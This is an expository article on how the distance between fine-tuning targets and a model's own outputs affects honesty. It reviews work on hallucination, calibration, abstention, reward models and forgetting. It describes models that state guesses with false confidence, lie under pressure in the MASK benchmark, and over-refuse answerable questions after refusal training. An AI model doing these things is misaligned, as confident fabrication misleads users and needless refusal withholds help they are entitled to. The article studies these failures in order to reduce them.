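# How Far Training Targets Can Sit from a Model's Own Outputs Before Honesty Degrades

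## Four kinds of training target and what honesty means for a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Developers build a chat assistant in two broad steps. In pre-training, they fit the model to an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. In post-training, they adapt it to answer questions and follow instructions, largely using example answers. Each example is a training target, the text that developers want the model to produce or prefer for a given prompt.

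Some targets come from people, some from the model itself, and some from the model with corrections by someone better informed. The origin matters because a target may contain facts that the model never stored in pre-training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment on this problem. A model wrote more accurate biographies when it could look things up first. But when it had to write without looking things up, it was less accurate after training on those biographies than after training on its own unaided ones, which contained more errors.

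### Training on answers

A model's probability for a whole answer is a product of its probabilities for the single tokens. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises this probability for a fixed target by minimising the loss

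$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training set. A token that the model already expected adds little to the loss, and a surprising token adds a lot. The loss makes no distinction between a surprising turn of phrase and a surprising fact.

Zhao and colleagues divide post-training methods by where the text comes from. On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data comes from people, other models or an earlier version of the same model. Off-policy text can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, but it also creates a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token after text from another source, while in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, found that when a model's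 own samples were replaced with another model's, the gains shrank to at most 1.7 points and often vanished.

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a mark for the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers sample pairs from a model that has been through SFT, ask people to choose, fit a separate reward model to the choices, and then train the language model to score well on it without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Let $g(y)$ be the log-probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. DPO then minimises

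$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse one down. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $g$, so it can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor.

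Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model. When they don't, the paper recommends first training the reference model on the better answers, which narrows the mismatch.

### One question, four targets

To compare the kinds of target, suppose a user asks for a short account of Ilse Varnholt, a little-known botanist invented for this example. A person who has read about her writes that she studied mosses, collected plants in the Faroe Islands, taught in Uppsala and died in 1931. The model can recall only the first of these facts. On its own, it writes, "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1918." The year is a guess, and the model would give a different one on another attempt.

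Of the four, only the fact about mosses is a known claim for this model, meaning one that it recalls consistently when asked in several ways without help.

| Kind of target | What it would say (invented) | Claims the model cannot recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | "Varnholt studied mosses, collected plants in the Faroe Islands, taught in Uppsala and died in 1931." | 3 of 4 |
| Self-revision | "Varnholt studied mosses. I am not sure when she died." | 0 of 1 |
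| Critique-edited answer | "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1931." | 1 of 2 |
| On-policy preference pair | Better: "Varnholt studied mosses. I don't know her dates." Worse: "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1924." | Better: 0 of 1. Worse: 1 of 2 |

In self-revision, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The table shows a good outcome, but the model had no new information and could just as easily have replaced 1918 with 1924. For the critique-edited answer, an editor with a reference book corrected the year in the same draft. For the preference pair, the developers sampled two answers from the model and marked the one without the guess as better.

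Real pipelines use all of this material. For their main experiments, Lin and colleagues took 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, and replaced the human answers to factual questions with the model's own samples. In their biography experiments, they also built preference pairs in two ways. One used a fact-checking program to rank the model's own samples, and the other treated a lookup-aided answer as better than an unaided one.

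An editor can remove a model's unsupported claims or correct them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called Evidence Rewrite, in which a program splits the model's draft into single claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and passes the supported ones to a second model that writes the final answer. This procedure would remove Varnholt's year of death, whereas the editor in the table corrected it and so added a fact that the model did not have.

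### Three distances

A training target can differ from what the model would have written in at least three ways, and the evidence on honesty is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

Text distance is how improbable a target's wording is under the model before training. The natural measure for one target is its negative log-probability, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The natural measure for a source of targets $q$, such as a team of human writers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers from that source.

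Knowledge distance is the share of a target's claims that are not known claims for the model. The measure builds on a method from Becker and colleagues, who break an answer into claims, leave out whatever the prompt already states, and sort the rest into known and unknown by questioning the model. The claim that Varnholt was a botanist does not count because the user stated it. The human demonstration has a knowledge distance of three quarters. By comparison, Becker and colleagues found that about a fifth of the factual claims in the Open Assistant answers were unknown to a model with four billion parameters.

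The information gap is whatever the target's author could see when writing but the model cannot see when answering, such as an open reference book, a page of search results, or the solution to an exercise.

A chatbot would not write "It was to mosses that Varnholt bent her scholarly eye." If that sentence has twelve tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in fifty, its negative log-probability is about 47 (in natural-log units). But its knowledge distance is zero, because it states only the fact that the model can recall. By contrast, the editor's change from 1918 to 1931 adds only about 0.5 to the negative log-probability, because the model is guessing the year and spreads its probability over many years, perhaps 5% on 1918 and 3% on 1931. The edited answer is therefore very close to the model's own in text distance, even though the model cannot recall half of the claims in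 it.

The unedited draft also has a knowledge distance of one half, because a guess is not a known claim. On-policy text is close in wording to the model's outputs because the model wrote it, but it can still include claims the model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues use this point to argue against the assumption that a model's own samples are automatically safe to train on. They add that even a claim the model recalls with perfect consistency may be false.

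The information gap can also vary by itself. An editor who consults three encyclopedias and then writes only that Varnholt studied mosses has read a lot but added nothing new to the target, except perhaps the confident tone of someone who has just checked. An expert who writes all four facts from memory has consulted nothing, and so differs from the model only in knowledge. Some training methods create an information gap inside a single model. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) proposes a loop in which a model learns from a teacher that is a running average of the model's own recent versions. The two have almost the same stored knowledge, but the teacher has access to extra material that the learner does not get.

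### Honesty and truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

Honesty here means saying what one believes, with the confidence one has. It differs from truthfulness, which depends on whether a statement matches the world. The definition includes confidence because people rely on how firmly a thing is said. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its document on how Claude should behave that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

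Suppose an error in an old obituary got into the pre-training text, so the model gives Vienna as Varnholt's birthplace however the question is phrased, when she was born in Graz. Its answer "Vienna" is false but honest. Now suppose the model, which gives 1931 a probability of only 3%, states flatly that she died in 1931. The statement is true, but it is dishonest because the model had no settled belief about the year and was far less certain than it sounded. A user who trusts that tone will be misled when the model answers questions about other botanists in the same way.

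Some philosophers think this definition is too weak. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) ties honesty to trust: an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the agent's cooperation. The paper borrows the case of Mary, whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true and which she believes, but she had a date with him the night before. A definition based only on belief would count her reply as honest. This objection is sound for conversation in general, but it matters less for questions like the one about Varnholt, where the worry is that a model will state a guess as if it knew the answer. Such a guess is also dishonest on the trust account, because speakers are expected to consider whether a listener will rely on what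 they say. The paper also holds that honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. Anyone who doubts that current models qualify can read "honest" here as shorthand for a match between what a model states and what it can be shown to have stored.

That match is hard to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get around this with a behavioural test. They treat a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief if the answer stays the same across repeated and related questions, and they count a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs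 (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60), so a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty. But MASK records no lie where a model has no consistent belief, so it would pass the flat statement that Varnholt died in 1931, a failure that only measures of confidence would catch.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the claims that it puts forward with 70% confidence, 70% should be true. This is a property of many answers together. One lucky year of death proves nothing, but if a model states the years of a hundred obscure botanists as plain fact and gets three right, the miscalibration is obvious. (Evans and colleagues place calibration under a wider notion of truthfulness, so the labels differ between authors.)

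Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, build their definition around it: an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits to those it does not. Their main test of what a model knows is to sample several answers to each question and see whether the share of correct ones reaches a threshold. To score a model after training they combine two numbers. Prudence is the share of questions it now declines, among those that it got wrong or declined before and still does not answer correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share it now declines among those that it used to get right. The honesty score is

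$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{prudence}} + 1 - S_{\text{over-conservativeness}}\right).$$

The score sensibly gives one half both to a model that declines everything and to a model that never declines. Its weakness is that Yang and colleagues infer knowledge from correct answers, so the model that sincerely places Varnholt's birth in Vienna would count as ignorant, and its answer would count as a failure of prudence.

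### FActScore

Most experiments on long answers report a measure of truthfulness, and the commonest is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a reference source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

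A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues measured it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% overall, and its score fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the rarest. Questions about obscure people are therefore useful for detecting guessing.

The score has two limits that affect almost every result about training targets. The first is that it measures only precision, so a model can score higher by saying less, and the result depends on how refusals are counted. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as a fully supported answer. Their best model refused 252 of 500 biographies and scored 76.4, against 34.1 for ordinary SFT, which produced four refusals. Without refusals, the scores are about 52 and 34. The best model scores higher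 under either convention, but more than half of the reported gain comes from refusals.

FActScore's other limit is that it doesn't measure belief or confidence, so the lucky guess of 1931 gets full marks while the sincere answer "Vienna" gets none. When a model's FActScore drops after training, the model may have become less honest by guessing more freely, or it may have acquired false beliefs that it reports faithfully, which is not a loss of honesty.

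### The question and four explanations

How far can a target sit from a model's own outputs before the model starts to assert what it does not know, and which of the three distances causes this? Researchers have offered four explanations.

- Becker and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues before them, hold that targets with unknown facts teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it has the fact.
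- Kaplan and colleagues, in work from 2026, attribute the harm to forgetting, because learning new facts interferes with the facts that the model already stores.
- Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, locates the trouble in the author's extra information, which an imitating model has to fill in by guessing and then treats as if it had seen it.
- Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the weight on training objectives and tests that favour a guess over an admission of ignorance, and show that errors would arise even from training data without a single mistake in it.

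## The view that unknown facts in targets teach a model to guess with confidence

The claim that unknown facts teach a model to guess rests on Gao's 2021 argument about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to make human demonstrations as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning is one example. The people who write demonstrations often know things the model does not, and nothing in a finished answer shows which words depended on that knowledge.

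Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer and $h$ a relevant fact that the author knows and the model does not. The author writes according to $P(y \mid x, h)$, but the model has only $x$ to go on. Over many examples, its loss is lowest when it reproduces the average

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x),$$

where $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability of each possible fact given the prompt alone. Drawing an answer from this average is the same as drawing $h$ from $P(h \mid x)$ and then writing what someone who had observed $h$ would write. A model that imitates perfectly therefore guesses the missing fact and acts as if it had seen it. The content of the guess comes from the model's own beliefs, while the confidence comes from the author.

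Take Varnholt's birthplace again, this time for a model with no settled belief about it. The model gives Graz 50%, Vienna 30% and Linz 20%. The authors of its training answers all knew the birthplaces they wrote about and stated them flatly, so the model also names one town flatly. If its beliefs are calibrated, then over many questions like this one a sampled answer is right with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38,$$

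because the model has to draw a town and that town has to be the true one. If the developers have it always give the likeliest town, it is right 50% of the time. Either way, the user reads a sentence in the tone of someone who has looked the matter up. "Probably Graz, but I'm not sure" would be the honest answer, and it has a probability of zero in the average, because nobody who knew the town would write it.

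A model trained by imitation also learns to admit gaps in its knowledge as often as its demonstrators do. Gao's example is clarifying questions. A person who knows more than the model needs to ask fewer of them, and the model learns to ask at that person's rate. By the same reasoning, a model will say "I don't know" to the questions that puzzled its demonstrators, whether or not it could answer them. Conversely, a model with more information than its demonstrators learns to ask for things it already has, which Gao thought less dangerous. The missing $h$ need not be a fact about the world. For example, a model that is worse than its demonstrators at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as rarely as they do. Gao worried most that a model gives no warning when it has filled a gap with a guess.

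Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved a version of the averaging result for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher. If the teacher sees the full state $s$ of the environment and the student sees only part of it, $o = f(s)$, then the student that imitates best follows

$$\pi^{\mathrm{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\mathrm{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right],$$

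the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look alike to the student. One of their examples has four doors. The first opens with a code, which the student could find by trial and error, and pays 1. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two cost 2, and the paying door changes every round. The teacher can see which door pays and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher picks among the three at random, earns $(2-2-2)/3 = -2/3$ on average, and never tries the code because the teacher never needed it. For a language model, "I don't know" is like the door with the code, a safe option that well-informed demonstrators have no reason to show.

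The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy and is trained until it fits perfectly. A language model trained for a few passes over some thousands of examples is far from meeting these assumptions, so the proof shows the direction in which training pushes the model but not how far it moves in a real run.

The figures of 38% and 50% also depend on the model's beliefs being calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this is mostly true of pre-trained models. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When pre-trained models answered directly in a word or a sentence, this confidence nearly always matched how often the largest group was right, even for models with under a billion parameters. This directly supports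 the 50%, but the 38% also depends on the two smaller probabilities being correct. In a comparison of three related models, the pre-trained model and the one after SFT were both better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. Supervised training therefore need not distort the spread of a model's answers over repeated attempts. But a user normally sees only one answer, such as "She was born in Graz", which doesn't show that the model's confidence is 50%.

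### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chat assistants in a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder. He described a pre-trained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and produces answers. If a training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", the model learns to find a fact it has and report it. Another example might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the graph does not contain that answer, the model learns to produce a film title without a fact to support it, even though the target is correct. The people who write the examples can't prevent this by being careful, because they don't know what is in the graph.

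Schulman expected the same trouble when developers train a small model on a large one's answers, as the makers of Alpaca had done with answers from an OpenAI model. Wee (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, later found that a small model gave more wrong answers on unseen questions after training on a larger model's data than after training on its own. This fits Schulman's prediction, though data from two models can differ in more than the facts they contain.

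The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg sets out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge. It does not apply to requests for stories, or to summaries of a text the user supplies, where the model has the same information as the person who wrote the target summary. When a model is trained on a factual answer it doesn't know, Goldberg argues, it may simply memorise the question and answer. This does no harm but has little use, since developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. Otherwise the model generalises from the pair and learns to make things up, and it learns this more thoroughly the more effective the training is.

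Goldberg also describes the opposite harm, in which a model trained on another assistant's answers copies that assistant's refusals too, and so may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. Schulman made the related point that incorrect targets can teach a model to withhold information it has stored. Guessing and withholding both come from a mismatch between the target and the model's knowledge, and an author who writes targets without seeing that knowledge can cause either.

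Readers raised two objections in the comments on Goldberg's post. One was that if training adjusts all of a model's weights, it adds the missing fact to the graph, just as pre-training would, and so doesn't teach the model to lie. This is a fair point about the question in the training set, but the dilemma concerns the next question, on which the model has still learned nothing. The other objection cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant. By this reader's account, the paper showed fewer hallucinations after supervised training than before it or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model. An overall hallucination rate is weak evidence here because it does not separate questions whose answers the model knew from the rest, and the argument is about that difference. Goldberg's assumption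 that memorising is harmless is more open to challenge. Kaplan and colleagues reject it because, on their account, storing new facts causes the damage.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction that they could test. They call a training example unfamiliar if the pre-trained model does badly on its question. On such examples the model has no stored association that leads from the question to the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to get. The best it can do is a "blind guess", a single distribution over answers that it uses for all of them:

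$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target or reward for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P(y)$ does not depend on the question, so the guess is blind. For SFT, the solution is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar targets. If half of the obscure people in a training set came from London, the model should answer "London" about half the time when asked where another obscure person came from. This is Gao's average in the extreme case where the prompt contains no information about $h$.

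Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model falls back on this distribution as test questions become less familiar. They first fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. One training set had targets spread evenly over the four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The other kept the even spread for familiar questions, but its targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions got harder for the pre-trained model, the first model's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's towards an even split between B and C. Because the two runs differed only in the targets for unfamiliar questions, those targets must have determined what each model fell back on.

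The second test used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong, and they trained three models:

| Targets for the training questions | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| The correct answer if familiar, "I don't know" if unfamiliar | Mostly "I don't know" |
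| As many "I don't know" targets, placed without regard to familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", much as on familiar questions |

The third model is the control. Its targets included "I don't know" as often as the second model's, but it did not learn when to say it. Examples of "I don't know" are therefore not enough to make a model honest about its limits, which fits Gao's point that an imitator copies the rate of such answers. The unknown-facts view is about the first model, whose targets were all true but still taught it to answer questions it had no answer to.

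These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They do not show whether training all the weights would store the missing facts instead of teaching the model to guess.

### What rewards change

Gao and Goldberg both expected reinforcement learning to reduce the problem, because a model that guesses too freely will collect bad scores. Kang and colleagues tested this with two reward schemes. Both paid 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining cost 3 under one scheme and nothing under the other. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

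$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

from answering. This is more than −3 whenever $p$ is above zero, so under the first scheme it always pays to guess. Under the second, answering pays only above 60% confidence. A random choice among four letters earns −1.75 on average, and even the likeliest town for Varnholt, at 50%, earns −0.5, so the model should decline in both cases. The trained models behaved accordingly. On unfamiliar questions, the first scheme produced more and more random guesses and the second more and more abstentions.

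Goldberg had warned that reinforcement learning cannot reward an "I don't know" that the model never produces. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the models to abstain at a fixed rate, 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. Both reward schemes started from the same kind of model, so their results differed because they scored abstaining differently. The runs show that a model can learn to guess confidently from a reward alone, so unknown facts in the targets are enough to cause the harm but are not required for it.

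Scoring every claim in long answers, such as biographies, is too slow during training, so developers use a reward model to estimate the score. A reward model is a fine-tuned language model with the same gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. When the unfamiliar examples in training were all correct answers, the models learned to label any answer they could not check as correct, and when those examples were all false, they learned to label it as false.

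They then trained two reward models for biographies and for plot summaries of books and films. A standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that states many facts Llama 2 cannot verify. A conservative one learned from Llama 2's own answers, which tend to be wrong on exactly the subjects that are unfamiliar to it, so that unfamiliar claims mostly came with low scores. A fact-checking program supplied the labels for both, with 2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. On unfamiliar subjects the standard reward model gave scores far above the true ones, and the conservative one did not. The models trained against them produced the following average shares of true facts:

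| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Wikipedia's opening sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The best model made far fewer false statements than the SFT model and at least as many true ones, so it did not reach these shares only by saying less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The best model said that the series features puppets, though it wrongly called it a series of short films. The result extends the unknown-facts argument from the model that writes to the model that judges, because a judge that learns to approve facts it cannot check will also reward invented details.

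### Can a model tell what it does not know?

All of this assumes that the model has some internal signal of how familiar a question is. Without one, it could not learn to respond differently to questions it knows and questions it doesn't, and the second TriviaQA model would have behaved like the third.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, some directions were active almost only for players, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it did not recognize. When they strengthened an "unknown" direction in the two-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly every question. When they strengthened a "known"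 direction, it made up details about a basketball player who does not exist. They had found the directions with autoencoders trained on the pre-trained model, so the signal existed before anyone taught the model to refuse. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

A model's confidence in its own words also helps predict whether its answer is right. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured the average log-probability that six small models gave to the tokens of their answers. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. They then trained the models to say "I'm not sure" wherever this confidence was low, without checking whether the answers were right. These models did about as well as models trained with correctness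 labels. But on 36% of all questions, the answer was wrong and the confidence was too high for this method to flag it.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined where that blind spot comes from. They sorted Llama 3's errors by whether the model had drawn on anything it stored about the subject. To do this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. When a model says an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, blocking the name changes little, because the model has nothing stored about her. When it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real and strong association that gives the wrong answer. Errors of the first kind were easy to tell from correct answers by the model's internal state (86% to 93% on the same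 scale as above), but errors by association were hard to tell from correct answers (48% to 69%).

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse. After training on errors not based on any association, it refused 82% of new errors of that kind but only 28% of errors by association. Training directly on errors by association raised the second figure to just 33%. The model trained on the first kind of error also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, a substantial case of the opposite harm that Goldberg described.

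The premise therefore holds for the questions that matter most to this view. A model can usually detect that it has nothing stored about an obscure person like Varnholt, and about 84% of the errors in the Llama 3 data were of this kind. It does much worse on famous subjects, where errors by association make up a larger share. But those errors resemble the sincere mistake about Vienna in section 1, so changing the training targets to improve honesty would probably not remove them.

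### Is distance itself the problem?

The blind-guess experiments, which varied the label on unfamiliar questions, can also support the view that distance itself is harmless and that the damage comes from confident answers, whoever wrote them, to questions the model cannot answer. This view weakens the case for keeping targets close to the model's own outputs. A pre-trained model that has just read a trivia question is very unlikely to continue with "I don't know", so that target is far from the model in text distance, yet training on it made the model more honest. A confident guess that the model wrote itself is close in wording but could make the model less honest.

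As a control, Asaria and colleagues trained each of their six models on its own answers to every question, right or wrong, so the targets had almost no text distance from the model's outputs. The share of wrong answers changed little, rising from 71% to 74% for the smallest model and staying at 58% for the largest Qwen model. This training did not reduce guessing or make it much worse, but these chat models already guessed freely, so the test could not show whether such targets would teach guessing to a model that did not already do it.

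The objection is sound against text distance. It is weaker against knowledge distance, which classifies both cases correctly because "I don't know" contains no unknown claims and a model's own guess does. Knowledge distance is harder to apply to long answers. The blind-guess formula describes questions about which a model knows nothing, whereas a typical long target mixes known and unknown claims. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover such mixtures. One unknown date in a paragraph of familiar facts might teach a model to invent dates, or it might have no effect beyond that paragraph.

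The account also does not explain why a model would start making mistakes about facts it already knew. Learning to guess blindly should change a model's answers only to unfamiliar questions, as it did on MMLU. But Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that as a model eventually learns new facts, it makes more errors about things it knew before. Ghosal and colleagues, in 2024 work summarised in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), found that models trained on widely known facts end up more accurate than models trained on obscure ones.

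## The view that learning new facts damages facts already stored

Any account of the harm has to explain why a model loses some facts it already knew when it learns new ones. Gekhman and colleagues measured this loss by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions and varying the share of answers the model did not know beforehand.

### Sorting facts by how reliably a model recalls them

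To control that share, they needed to test what the model knew. Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), gives the pre-trained model each question in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, the model gives its most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. The question's category depends on how many of these answers are correct.

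| Category | Model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The likeliest answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | The likeliest answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | The likeliest answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
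| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A HighlyKnown fact is close to what section 1 called a known claim. The Unknown category was also largely accurate, since even after fine-tuning the models got at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. They trained models on these sets for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the models had memorised every answer. The people and places in the test questions did not appear in training, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in pre-training.

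The models learned Unknown examples far more slowly than the others. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when they had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. It then fell as they learned the rest. A straight-line formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

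Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are Unknown, learning all the Unknown ones lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

A set with more Unknown examples also has fewer known ones, which could by itself lower accuracy. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples and trained on what was left. This made almost no difference at the early peak, but after 50 epochs the models that had trained on Unknown examples did clearly worse than those that had not. The damage therefore came from learning the new facts, and a developer who stops early can avoid most of it. Without early stopping, accuracy fell even on the best-known facts. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early peak and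 55.8% after 50 epochs.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues took this damage as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without knowledge behind them. Their main reason was that accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from training, though by less (up to 6 points, against 14 for the kinds in training). For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. They also replaced every Unknown answer in training with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered was then 61.8% both at the early peak and after 50 epochs. A learned habit of guessing would explain that result, but forgetting would explain it equally well, because "I don't know" contains no new fact for the model to store.

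### The case for forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts disturb the model's record of old ones. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained three open models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. The figures here are for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

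Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the new facts, and levelled off afterwards. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less well, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions.

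Next they limited which parts of the model could change. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
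|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without Unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

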